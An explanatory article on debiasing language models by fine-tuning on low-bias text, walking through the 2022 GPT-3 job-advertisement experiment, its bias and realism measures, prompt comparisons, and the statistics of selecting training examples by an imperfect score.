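# Fine-tuning language models on low-bias text: effects on bias and realism

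## What fine-tuning on low-bias text is and how it is judged

A language model is a program that learns to generate text from very large collections of human writing, and it picks up the biases in that writing. It may write "he" for an engineer and "she" for a nurse, or attach a hostile stereotype to a religious group. One remedy is fine-tuning on low-bias text. Developers take a model that has finished its main training and train it further on a small set of examples with little bias, hoping it will write more like them. An alternative that takes less work is to leave the model unchanged and ask for unbiased text in the prompt, the instruction that a user types.

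In *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) compared these options. They asked how biased the resulting advertisements were and how easily one could tell them from human-written ones. The answers to both questions depend heavily on what one measures and compares.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program running the model picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The carpenter put down", a model might give "his" a probability of 0.6 and "her" 0.05 (the numbers are invented), so over many generated texts the carpenters would mostly be men. The probabilities come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers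 that training adjusts.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again, so that the model gives higher probability to a new and smaller set of texts. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective essentially as follows:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\theta}\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of examples, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that should follow it, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything in $y$ before that token, and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. Training starts from the model's existing weights and adjusts them in many small steps to increase the sum.

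The objective rewards the model for predicting the examples as they are and has no term for bias, so the model learns their length, layout, vocabulary and subject matter along with any lack of bias. One round of training can therefore change both bias and realism, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which property of the examples caused the changes.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a second model as large as the first, which takes a lot of compute to train and a lot of space to store. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction, adding the product $BA$ of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix $W_0$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reported that the trainable weights could be as few as 0.01% of the total. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found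 that the two methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, the range relevant to low-bias data. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure.

The starting model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions. This further training often applies the objective above to pairs of requests and good answers, a step that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common first stage in fitting models to human preferences. An instruction-tuned model may therefore already have had some training against biased output, which may leave less for low-bias text to correct.

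### Four ways of making low-bias data

Low-bias data are training examples selected, edited or written to score low on some measure of bias. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) covers many techniques for producing them, most of which are variations on four basic ones.

The simplest way to get low-bias text is to select it from real texts. Borchers and colleagues scored real job advertisements for bias and kept the least biased 10% for each job title. Every example stays as a person wrote it, which should help realism, but the method needs a large enough pool of texts and a score that ranks them sensibly.

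Filtering a large corpus, by contrast, discards the worst texts and keeps the rest. A crude version drops every web document that contains a word on a blocklist. Harmful documents that avoid the listed words get through, and according to the survey, such lists can also remove a disproportionate amount of writing by minorities.

A third approach is to rewrite texts or swap words in them. Its best-known form is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training sentences with the terms for one group replaced by those for another. For "The engineer said he would review the code", it adds a copy with "she" instead of "he". Some variants keep only the swapped version, and others make the sentence neutral by using "they". The swaps rely on lists of word pairs, which are never complete, and mechanical swaps can produce bad grammar or nonsense, such as a sentence about a man's pregnancy.

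Finally, people can write the examples by hand. In a 2021 project by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison, a person wrote prompts and answers that showed the desired behaviour on sensitive topics, and the team revised the set after testing the model on it. Writing by hand gives the most control over content but costs the most per example, and the model will learn the writer's style as well as their values.

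### What each comparison isolates

An experiment on low-bias fine-tuning can have four conditions. In the zero-shot baseline, the unchanged model gets a plain instruction, such as "Write a job ad for a carpenter", with no examples. Prompt-based debiasing also uses the unchanged model but asks it for unbiased or inclusive text. The ordinary-data control is the same model fine-tuned on comparable text that nobody selected or edited for low bias. The fourth condition is the model fine-tuned on the low-bias data.

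| Comparison | What differs | What a gap in the results reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based debiasing against zero-shot baseline | The wording of the request | The effect of asking |
| Ordinary-data control against zero-shot baseline | Further training on text of the same kind | The effect of fine-tuning as such |
| Low-bias data against ordinary-data control | How someone chose or edited the examples | The effect of the low-bias data |
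| Low-bias data against zero-shot baseline | Both the training and the choice of examples | The total effect, with its causes mixed |
| Low-bias data against prompt-based debiasing | The whole method | Which option works better in practice |

Any claim that the examples helped because of their low bias depends on the comparison in the third row. If a model writes less biased advertisements after training on low-bias ones, ordinary advertisements might have had the same effect, because they are drier than what the model writes by default and leave less room for loaded adjectives. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, point out that much earlier work could not distinguish these explanations because it compared the fine-tuned model only with the untouched one. They compare against both the untouched model and one trained on ordinary advertisements,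 and they keep the ordinary dataset about the same size as the edited ones so that the models get similar amounts of training.

Comparisons with prompts have a different weakness. A request for unbiased text can be worded in countless ways, so testing a handful of them is weak evidence of how well the best one would work. Prompts that work on one model also may not work as well on another, especially when the first is a base model and the second is instruction-tuned.

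### Two kinds of harm

"Bias" covers many problems that can occur separately. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) sort them into two kinds of harm. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a social group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. An advertisement that assumes a nurse is a woman does representational harm, whoever reads it. A carpentry advertisement does allocational harm if its wording discourages women from applying and they lose the chance of the job.

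Biased text may lead to real-world disparities, but this has to be shown. Blodgett and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 21% cited allocational harms as one of their motivations, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce them. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) still described real-world disparities from generated text as rarely benchmarked. Measuring them is laborious. For job advertisements, for example, researchers would need to know who applied.

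Even for representational harm, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish a system's behaviour, such as producing a text, from the effects of that behaviour on the world. On their account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are behaviours, and the harm lies in the social hierarchies they entrench. They define stereotyping, roughly, as treating the members of a group as alike, as different from outsiders, and as authentic members because of some trait, which can be flattering. Erasure fails to recognise differences that matter to people, for example by denying that bisexuality exists.

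A bias score is the number a text or model receives on a stated measure. It describes behaviour, and how well it tracks either kind of harm depends on the measure.

### Measures of bias

Word lists are the easiest measure to apply. A researcher takes a list of words that earlier work has linked to one gender and divides the number of listed words in a text by the total number of words. Six listed words in a 200-word advertisement give a score of 0.03. One list that Borchers and colleagues use codes "adventurous" and "stubborn" as masculine and "affectionate" and "kind" as feminine. The method needs only the text, not access to the model's internals, but it ignores context. Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that it will detect overt wording better than covert bias and that the lists may carry biases of their own.

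Sentence-preference benchmarks test the probabilities a model assigns to sentences instead of the text it writes. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine types of bias. The sentences in each pair differ only in the words that identify a group, such as "Women are bad at driving" and "Men are bad at driving" (an invented example). The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50. The original scoring method compares the probabilities of the words that the two sentences share, whereas *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) uses the words that differ, so published CrowS-Pairs scores are not always comparable.

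*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the pairs are short and stand alone, and that some of the anti-stereotypical sentences sound implausible. A model might reject such a sentence because it sounds odd. The score also counts a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one. Perhaps most awkwardly, a model so damaged that it chooses at random would score a perfect 50. StereoSet, a similar benchmark, guards against this by adding a meaningless option to each item and lowering the combined score of a model that prefers it.

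Toxicity classifiers, such as the widely used Perspective API, are separate models that estimate how likely readers are to find a text offensive. Researchers typically generate several continuations of each prompt and report either the average of each prompt's highest score or the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. Classifiers are suited to detecting slurs and threats but may miss a politely worded stereotype. They have also wrongly flagged African-American English more often than standard English, so a model can get a low toxicity score partly by avoiding that dialect.

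Human raters can consider context and tone that the automatic measures miss, but rating is slow, and the results depend on who the raters are and what instructions they get. Blodgett and colleagues describe a study in which annotators labelled fewer tweets in African-American English as offensive when given information about dialect.

The direction of a bias matters as well as its size with any of these measures. An over-corrected model has shifted past balance and favours the other group. Görge and colleagues count male and female completions of sentences such as "The nurse is a …" and score the distance from an even split. Completions that are 70% female and completions that are 30% female both score 0.2, so they also report which group is ahead.

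### Measures of realism and quality

Realism is how hard it is to tell generated text from human text of the same kind. One way to score it is to train a classifier, called a discriminator, on labelled samples of both. A text's score is the probability the discriminator assigns to it being human-written. This score reflects any difference the discriminator detects, including length or layout, and a weak discriminator makes all text look realistic. As a check, human judges can label texts as human or machine-made without being told which is which. If half the texts are generated, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

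Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens at each step. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training examples, so a fall in perplexity on similar text is nearly guaranteed. Perplexity on other text is more informative, because a rise suggests that the model has lost some of its general language ability.

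Other measures concern usefulness. Task accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test with known solutions, such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the sensible ending to a short passage. Task fit is whether the text does what the user asked, for example whether it advertises the right job. Semantic fidelity is how close a generated text is in meaning to what a person wrote in the same situation.

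Realism is different from overall quality. People often write vague and misleading advertisements, and a perfect imitation of one would be fully realistic. A machine-written advertisement might be immediately recognisable from its even tone and still state the pay, duties and required skills more clearly than most. Realism can also conflict with low bias, because a model that faithfully reproduces biased human writing reproduces the bias too. Selecting the least biased real texts is an attempt to avoid this conflict. Borchers and colleagues wanted realism because they assumed that human advertisements follow conventions that encourage people to apply. They left open whether an advertisement that readers recognise as machine-written could attract just as many applicants.

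## The job-advertisement experiment that compared fine-tuning with prompts

Borchers and colleagues presented their experiment in July 2022 at a workshop on gender bias in language processing. They wanted to know whether OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write job advertisements that neither encouraged nor discouraged applicants of one gender and were about as good as the ones people write. The paper's title comes from a GPT-3 advertisement for a "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail". They tested only Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

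### The fifteen jobs

The team started from official UK statistics on occupations. They kept jobs with at least 40,000 workers and at least 1,000 current advertisements on a popular British job site, and then measured which gender GPT-3 associated with each. They gave the model a prompt such as "What gender is the plumber? The plumber is a", let it add one token, and repeated this 1,000 times per job. From the answers they calculated a bias margin:

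$$B = \frac{0.5\,G - F}{0.5\,G} = 1 - \frac{2F}{G}$$

Here $G$ is the share of the 1,000 answers that named a gender and $F$ is the share that named a female one. The margin is 1 if every gendered answer was male, −1 if every one was female and 0 if they split evenly. The margin for engineers was 0.92, so about 4% of the gendered answers were female.

The team then took five jobs from each end of the scale and five from the middle:

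- **Male-biased** (0.92 to 1.00): plumber, engineer, carpenter, electrician, software developer
- **Female-biased** (−1.00 to −0.99): nurse, housekeeper, occupational therapist, secretary, social worker
- **Neutral** (−0.03 to 0.13): artist, tester, administrator, project manager, writer

The sample therefore includes the jobs for which GPT-3 showed the strongest stereotypes. The team used the margin only to choose the jobs and scored the advertisements with a different measure.

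### The prompts and the training sets

In January 2022 the team collected 85 real advertisements for each job, 1,275 in all, which they assumed people had written. For the zero-shot baseline they wrote nine neutral prompts that differed only in phrasing, such as "Write a job ad for a carpenter" and "Compose a job advertisement for a carpenter". GPT-3 generated 40 advertisements per job from each prompt, for a total of 5,400. For prompt-based debiasing they wrote nine more prompts that mentioned fairness or diversity, and generated the same number of advertisements. They kept OpenAI's default settings because a recruiter without technical training would probably do the same.

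They then made three training sets from the real advertisements and fine-tuned one model on each:

- **All advertisements:** 1,163 texts (the team do not explain why this is fewer than 1,275).
- **Low bias:** the least biased 10% for each job, 127 texts.
- **High bias:** the most biased 10% for each job, 125 texts.

Each fine-tuned model wrote 40 advertisements per job, or 600 in total. The high-bias model serves only as a check on whether models pick up the bias of their examples. If they do, it should become more biased.

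The low-bias set contains only eight or nine advertisements per job, which was a reasonable number to try at the time. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to developers a few weeks earlier and reported in *Customizing GPT-3 for your application* (2021) that the benefits began to appear with fewer than 100 examples.

### How the team scored bias

Borchers and colleagues used six lists of words that earlier researchers had linked to gender. For each advertisement, they calculated the share of its words that appeared on each list.

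| Word list | What it contains | In the final score? |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine-coded | 42 words and stems, such as "compet-" for "competitive" and "competition" | Yes |
| Feminine-coded | 40 words and stems | No |
| Superlatives | Words of extreme praise or criticism | Yes |
| Gender-laden | 2,311 words that earlier researchers had rated for how strongly they suggest a gender | Yes |
| Power and agency | Verbs that give their subject power or initiative, such as "dominates" | No |
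| Emotionally strong | Words rated above 0.75 out of 1 for pleasantness, intensity or dominance | Yes |

This gave six numbers per advertisement. To reduce these to one, the team used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising correlated measurements. The first component is the weighted combination of the six numbers that varies most across advertisements. The second is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. On the real advertisements, the first component explained 28% of the variation and the second 18%.

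Four of the lists pointed in a similar direction on these two components, which suggests that advertisements with many words from one list tended to have many from the others. The team interpreted the shared direction as male bias and averaged the four:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{n_{\text{masculine}} + n_{\text{superlative}} + n_{\text{gender-laden}} + n_{\text{strong}}}{4\,N_{\text{words}}}$$

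In an invented example, a 100-word advertisement has 2 masculine-coded words, 1 superlative, 6 gender-laden words and 15 emotionally strong words (one word can be on several lists). The counts add up to 24, and dividing by 400 gives 0.06. GPT-3's zero-shot advertisements averaged 0.059.

The team left feminine-coded words out of the score because it found their position in the analysis hard to interpret. The score therefore mainly measures male-leaning wording and is poor at detecting over-correction towards feminine-coded wording.

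The list of emotionally strong words is also very broad. It includes very pleasant words even if nobody associates them with men, so a model can lower its score by writing more drily. Salaries, addresses and closing dates probably lower the score too, since they add to the word count and few of them will be on any list.

The score may also not suit machine-written text. When the team repeated the principal component analysis on the zero-shot advertisements, they got a different pattern. They suggested that gender bias may look different in human and generated advertisements. If so, the four lists that belong together in human writing may not belong together in GPT-3's, which would make their average harder to interpret.

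### How the team scored realism

Paying people to judge more than 10,000 advertisements was not feasible, so the team trained a discriminator to do it. They used multinomial naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers. It learns from labelled examples how often each word occurs in human and in generated advertisements, then combines the evidence from each word in a new text, treated separately, into a probability that a person wrote it. It ignores word order, so a sensible advertisement and a random shuffle of the same words would get the same score. The team also tried BERT, a neural network that does use word order, but it performed little better and needed more computing power.

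Real advertisements averaged 2,846 characters and generated ones 514, so the discriminator could have done well on length alone. To prevent this, the team cut every text to 500 characters. The fine-tuned models' advertisements averaged 260 words, so the discriminator received roughly the first third of a typical one, and its score would not show whether the text became incoherent after that.

The discriminator's training data may also have made the test easier for the fine-tuned models. About 86% of all the generated advertisements came from the unchanged GPT-3, so the discriminator must have learned mostly to recognise GPT-3's default style, and a fine-tuned model could pass largely by dropping that style. The fine-tuned models had also trained on real advertisements from the same collection as the discriminator's examples of human writing, so any phrases they had memorised would have helped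 them pass.

In a separate human check, three annotators independently labelled a random sample of advertisements as human or machine-written. The sample included ten advertisements from each of the three job categories in each condition, and each advertisement's final label was the one most annotators chose. All three agreed in 86% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

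### The results

The bias column gives the percentage change from the zero-shot baseline, so negative numbers are improvements. Machine realism is the discriminator's average probability that a text was human-written. Human realism is the share of sampled texts that most annotators judged to be human-written.

| Condition | Advertisements | Bias | Machine realism | Human realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
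| Zero-shot baseline | 5,400 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Real advertisements | 1,275 | −15.4% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Prompt-based debiasing | 5,397 | −1.3% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned on all advertisements | 600 | −17.1% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned on low-bias advertisements | 600 | −41.8% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on high-bias advertisements | 596 | +9.0% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The large difference in realism was between the unchanged model and all three fine-tuned ones. GPT-3's zero-shot advertisements averaged 82 words and were easy to spot. After fine-tuning on real advertisements, the model wrote about three times as much, gave salaries, duties and required experience, and used paragraphs and bullet points.

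There is no good evidence that the low-bias examples made the text more realistic than other real advertisements did. A human score of 1.00 against 0.90 sounds like a clear win over the high-bias model, but with 30 texts each it is a difference of three advertisements, which could easily be chance. Even 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of around 0.9. (The 0.95 for the model trained on all advertisements is not a possible share of 30, so either that sample was a different size or the figure is slightly off.)

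GPT-3 started out more biased than the human writers, so training it to imitate them reduced its bias. The model trained on all advertisements scored 17.1% below the baseline, close to the real advertisements, which scored 15.4% below it. Yanni found a similar gap with a later model and a simpler measure in *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a poster from the University of Vienna. Using only the lists of masculine- and feminine-coded words, Yanni found that 78.5% of 836 advertisements by GPT-4 leaned masculine, against 15.1% of 839 human ones. Yanni had to exclude the heading "Responsibilities:" to avoid distorting the count, which shows how much word-list results can depend on layout.

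Selecting the least biased examples increased the reduction to 41.8%. The low-bias model scored about 30% lower than the model trained on all advertisements, which is the experiment's closest equivalent to a control trained on ordinary data. However, the two training sets differ in size by a factor of nine, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

The comparison with the high-bias model is cleaner because the two sets came from the same job site, covered the same jobs and were almost the same size. The low-bias model's score was about 47% lower, a gap that is hard to explain without the choice of examples. The score fell in all three job categories, so the reduction did not come from a single category, such as the male-biased jobs.

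Borchers and colleagues concluded that careful selection of examples matters and sample size does not. The first claim has decent support, but they did not really test the second, which would have required a random sample of 127 advertisements or a larger low-bias set. OpenAI reported that each doubling of the number of examples tended to improve quality further, though this referred to performance on customers' tasks, not bias. Borchers and colleagues also describe only one model per training set. Their error bars measure variation between jobs, not how much a second training run would have changed the results.

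### A possible difference in the starting model

The zero-shot baseline and the fine-tuned models may not have started from the same version of GPT-3. The team describe their model as a Davinci "adapted for natural language requests", which sounds like an instruction-tuned version. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) that its instruction-tuned InstructGPT models had become the default for developers.

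Developers probably could not fine-tune those models, though. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning only available for 'base models'?* quotes later company documentation that limited fine-tuning to four base models, including the original Davinci. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's record of retired models, lists the same four names under its old fine-tuning service. The team most likely prompted an instruction-tuned model and fine-tuned a base model, but they do not say so.

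If that is right, every comparison between a fine-tuned model and the zero-shot baseline reflects both the effect of the new examples and a difference in the underlying model. The difference in models probably matters little for bias, since Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT as slightly less toxic than GPT-3 but no less biased. It could matter more for realism, because the two kinds of model may write very differently by default. Comparisons among the three fine-tuned models avoid this problem, provided all three started from the same model.

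### How much the prompts differed

The average for prompt-based debiasing combines widely varying results. The table lists the nine requests in shortened form, with the raw bias score and the discriminator's realism score for each.

| What the prompt asked for or mentioned | Bias score | Machine realism |
|---|---|---|
| No gender bias | 0.063 | 0.007 |
| A fair and equal-opportunities employer | 0.062 | 0.008 |
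| A gender-neutral advertisement | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| An unbiased advertisement ("Compose") | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| An unbiased advertisement ("Write") | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| Equal appeal to men and women | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| A firm committed to diversity | 0.057 | 0.075 |
| A firm focused on diversity in hiring | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| A focus on hiring minority groups | 0.046 | 0.036 |
| *Average of the nine neutral prompts* | 0.059 | 0.004 |

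The neutral prompts all asked for the same thing but scored from 0.057 to 0.061, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. By that standard, asking directly for unbiased or gender-neutral text made no meaningful difference. Only the last two prompts scored below the neutral range, and both describe an employer's hiring priorities rather than a property of the text.

The best prompt scored about 22% below the neutral average, a bigger reduction than fine-tuning on all 1,163 advertisements achieved, though well short of the low-bias model's 41.8%. It was picked as the best of nine after the results were known, so its score may somewhat overstate how well prompting works. Still, a recruiter who tried several prompts and kept the best would have done much better than the −1.3% average.

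Borchers and colleagues write that prompting was, on average, marginally worse than the baseline, but their results table shows a slight improvement. The difference is tiny either way. The eight prompts other than the best one average 0.060, just above the neutral prompts. The team did find a small but statistically significant reduction for male-biased jobs.

*A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) cites the experiment as an example of prompts failing where fine-tuning worked. That summary fits the averages, but a test of nine prompts on one model cannot show that prompting fails in general. The same survey describes GPT-4 switching to "they" in an occupation task after a request for inclusive wording.

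### What went wrong in the generated texts

The team also published examples of bad output from every method. Some zero-shot texts were not advertisements. When asked for a social worker advertisement, GPT-3 wrote that such an advertisement should list responsibilities and qualifications. For an artist, it wrote a short definition of what artists do.

In some advertisements, traces of the diversity prompt appeared in the text. One engineer advertisement ended with "This is a gender neutral job ad." The prompt about minority groups, which had the best bias score, produced an artist advertisement that invited artists of colour to apply. An employer might want that invitation, but it differs from neutral wording, and the bias score cannot distinguish between the two.

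The fine-tuned models failed in other ways. One answered a request for a plumber advertisement with an advertisement for a locum nurse in Exeter. That text could still score very well on realism, because the discriminator checks only whether an advertisement looks human-written, not whether it is for the right job. It could also lower the bias score for plumbers because it is about nursing.

Another advertisement from a fine-tuned model, for an engineer, included the requirement "Willing to work as a Christian without compromising your values". A list of gendered words cannot flag a religious requirement, although such a requirement could put off far more applicants than a single use of "competitive". A third advertisement, for a writer, offered a bonus and then repeated the word "bonus" over and over.

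The team do not report how common any of these failures were or which of the three fine-tuned models produced them. This is a gap in the comparison, because a person would have to check every text from a method that sometimes produces an advertisement for the wrong job.

Borchers and colleagues also gave diversity prompts to fine-tuned models and report in a footnote that this worsened both bias and realism. They give no figures and do not say which prompts or training sets they combined.

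### Cost and stated limits

Computing for the whole experiment cost $362.84, which covered more than 12,000 generated advertisements and three rounds of fine-tuning. A company that wanted only the low-bias model would have paid less. Borchers and colleagues note that fine-tuning also requires some programming ability and enough existing text, which not every field has.

The researchers call word lists a blunt tool that may itself reinforce stereotypes about how men and women use language. They covered only male and female, partly because GPT-3 never gave a non-binary answer when they asked about the gender of a job, and they note that ready-made word lists for other groups may be hard to find. They did not test whether less biased wording changes who applies.

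They also expected few employers to generate whole advertisements soon, since someone would still have to review and adapt each one. That changed quickly. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, report a large field experiment in which an online labour market offered randomly chosen employers AI-written first drafts of their job posts. Those employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches between employers and workers did not rise. Their posts were more generic and less informative. The experiment did not isolate the effect of realism, but it suggests that a plausible advertisement is not enough to fill a job.

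Nobody can now repeat the 2022 experiment exactly, because on 4 January 2024 OpenAI shut down the original Davinci, its early instruction-tuned versions and the models that customers had fine-tuned from it. Researchers can still apply the method to other models, but they would have to deal with a weakness that Borchers and colleagues acknowledge: they used the same score to choose the low-bias advertisements and to measure the improvement.

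## What choosing training examples by a bias score can and cannot do

How serious that weakness is depends on what a model learns from the selected texts and how much of the score reflects bias.

### Why the output moves towards the examples in every respect

By making the example texts more probable, fine-tuning reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over texts, $P_\theta$, is from the distribution of the examples, $Q$:

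$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_{y} Q(y) \log \frac{Q(y)}{P_\theta(y)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A model that reached zero would match the examples, on average, on every measurable feature, including length, layout, wording, the share of texts that mention a salary, and the bias score. In practice, fine-tuning stops well short of this, because a model that fitted 127 advertisements perfectly could only reproduce them. But it still moves the output towards the examples on all of these features together.

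Fine-tuning on the least biased real advertisements can make a model's output less biased and more realistic at the same time, because the examples have both properties. The two goals are more likely to conflict if someone has edited the examples, because the model also learns any awkwardness the edits introduced.

Borchers and colleagues trained one model on all their real advertisements, without selecting for low bias, and its bias score still fell to about the level of those advertisements. The fine-tuned models matched the real advertisements less closely in length. Real advertisements ran to perhaps 450 words and the models' to 260. However, the team cut off every generated text at 500 tokens, usually under 400 words, so even a model that had learned to write full-length advertisements could not have produced them.

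Selecting examples by bias score can also change which topics they cover. The team kept the mix of jobs constant by choosing the lowest-scoring 10% of advertisements within each job title. If the team had taken the lowest 10% of the whole collection, jobs whose advertisements contain few listed words would have filled the training set. The topic can shift even within one title. "Engineer" covers people who repair boilers and people who design bridges, and advertisements for one may well score lower than advertisements for the other.

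### How much bias selection removes

Suppose the scores in a pool of texts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The lowest 10% are the texts more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, and their average distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

$$-\frac{\varphi(1.2816)}{0.10} = -\frac{0.1755}{0.10} = -1.755$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve.

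Only part of this is lower bias. Write the score as $S = B + E$, where $B$ is real bias and $E$ is everything else that affects the score. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected real bias of a text with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid S = s] = \mu_B + r\,(s - \mu_S), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B)}{\mathrm{Var}(B) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives essentially this equation for language models trained against an imperfect score. If half of the variance in the score reflects real bias, $r$ is 0.5, and the expected reduction in real bias is 0.5 × 1.755, or about 0.88 standard deviations of the score. The rest of the 1.755 comes from errors that happened to lower the selected examples' scores. Animal breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage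 their offspring will inherit.

| Share of texts kept | Texts per job from a pool of 85 | Average drop in score | Expected real drop if $r$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 or 43 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 17 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 8 or 9 | 1.755 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 4 | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| 1% | Fewer than 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

*Both drops are in standard deviations of the score.*

Stricter selection has diminishing returns. Keeping 1% of examples instead of 10% leaves a tenth as much training data but increases the expected reduction in bias by only about half. A mediocre score can still be useful. When 10% of examples are kept, a perfect measure of bias would reduce real bias by 1.755 standard deviations, and a score with half its variance due to error would achieve $\sqrt{0.5}$ times that, or about 71%.

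Nobody knows $r$ for the word-list score, and real scores won't be exactly normal, but there is some evidence that the normal model suits language-model output. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large model in place of human preferences, trained smaller models to predict its choices from up to 300,000 comparisons, and then optimised against the smaller models' scores. The true gain behaved much like the gain from picking among normally distributed values with noisy feedback. It grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and beyond a certain point, optimising harder without more comparisons did not help. Their formula does not carry over directly to a word list, because a word list does not learn from comparisons.

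Selection also works only if the texts in the pool differ in how biased they are. If every carpenter advertisement in the pool says "he", every one selected will too. A bias that the score doesn't measure, such as a religious requirement, will appear in the selected texts about as often as in the pool unless it is correlated with the score.

### Random and systematic error

The 0.88 describes the selected texts. How the score of newly generated texts compares depends on what kind of error the score contains.

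Random error has no pattern across texts. One recruiter happens to write "competitive salary" and another "good salary", and in a 50-word advertisement a single listed word changes the share by two percentage points. A model that memorised its examples would reproduce these chance choices, but one that learns mainly what the examples have in common will lose many of them, so the score of its new output moves back towards the average of the pool. Measuring this change would require the average score of the selected advertisements, which Borchers and colleagues do not give.

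A bias score has systematic error when a consistent feature of the texts, such as a dry tone, lowers the score without lowering bias. A model trained on those texts learns the feature as readily as it learns unbiased wording, so its new output scores low but the bias remains.

Psychologists who design tests make a related distinction between reliability and validity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) defines reliability as the consistency and precision of a test's scores, and validity as whether the test measures what it is meant to. It explains that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Random error makes a bias score less reliable, but systematic error can make the score wrong without reducing its reliability.

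As an invented example, suppose that 50% of the variance in a score is real bias, 30% is systematic error that a model can learn, and 20% is random error. The selected texts score 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. If the model reproduces everything except the random part, its output will score about 1.40 standard deviations below the mean, of which 0.88 is a real reduction in bias. A researcher who treated the whole drop in score as real would overstate the improvement by 60%.

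By the same reasoning, if another feature has a correlation of $\rho$ with the score, keeping the lowest-scoring tenth of examples lowers that feature's average by about $1.755\,\rho$ of its own standard deviations. For example, if the correlation is −0.4 between the score and the space given to salary and location, the selected advertisements would give these details 0.70 standard deviations more space on average than the pool.

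A word-list score divides the number of flagged words by the total number of words, so adding practical detail to an advertisement lowers its score without removing any gendered words. A 100-word advertisement with 6 flagged words scores 0.060. Adding 40 neutral words about the salary and location lowers the score by 29%, to 6/140, or 0.043.

This example is only an illustration, because the job-advertisement experiment did not measure how much of the fall came from added detail. But the fine-tuned models' advertisements were about three times as long as the zero-shot ones, so a lower share of listed words does not necessarily mean fewer of them. If the low-bias model's advertisements were of typical length for the fine-tuned models, they contained more listed words in total than the zero-shot ones. It is unclear whether applicants react to the share or the number. The comparison between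 the low-bias model and the one trained on all advertisements is less affected by this problem, unless the low-bias examples were unusually long or detailed.

### What happens when developers push a score too far

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues studied a version of it by treating one large model's scores as the truth, training smaller models to imitate those scores and then selecting or training text to please the smaller models. The true score first rose and then fell. For the simplest method, which generates $n$ texts and keeps the one with the best imitation score, the true score followed

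$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on how good the imitation is.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to texts unlike the ones the smaller models had learned from. With only independent, well-behaved noise, the true score would have kept rising, though more slowly than the imitation score. In their example, if longer answers are usually better, an imitation may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and it will keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. A bias score that drops with every added line of practical detail could fail in the same way.

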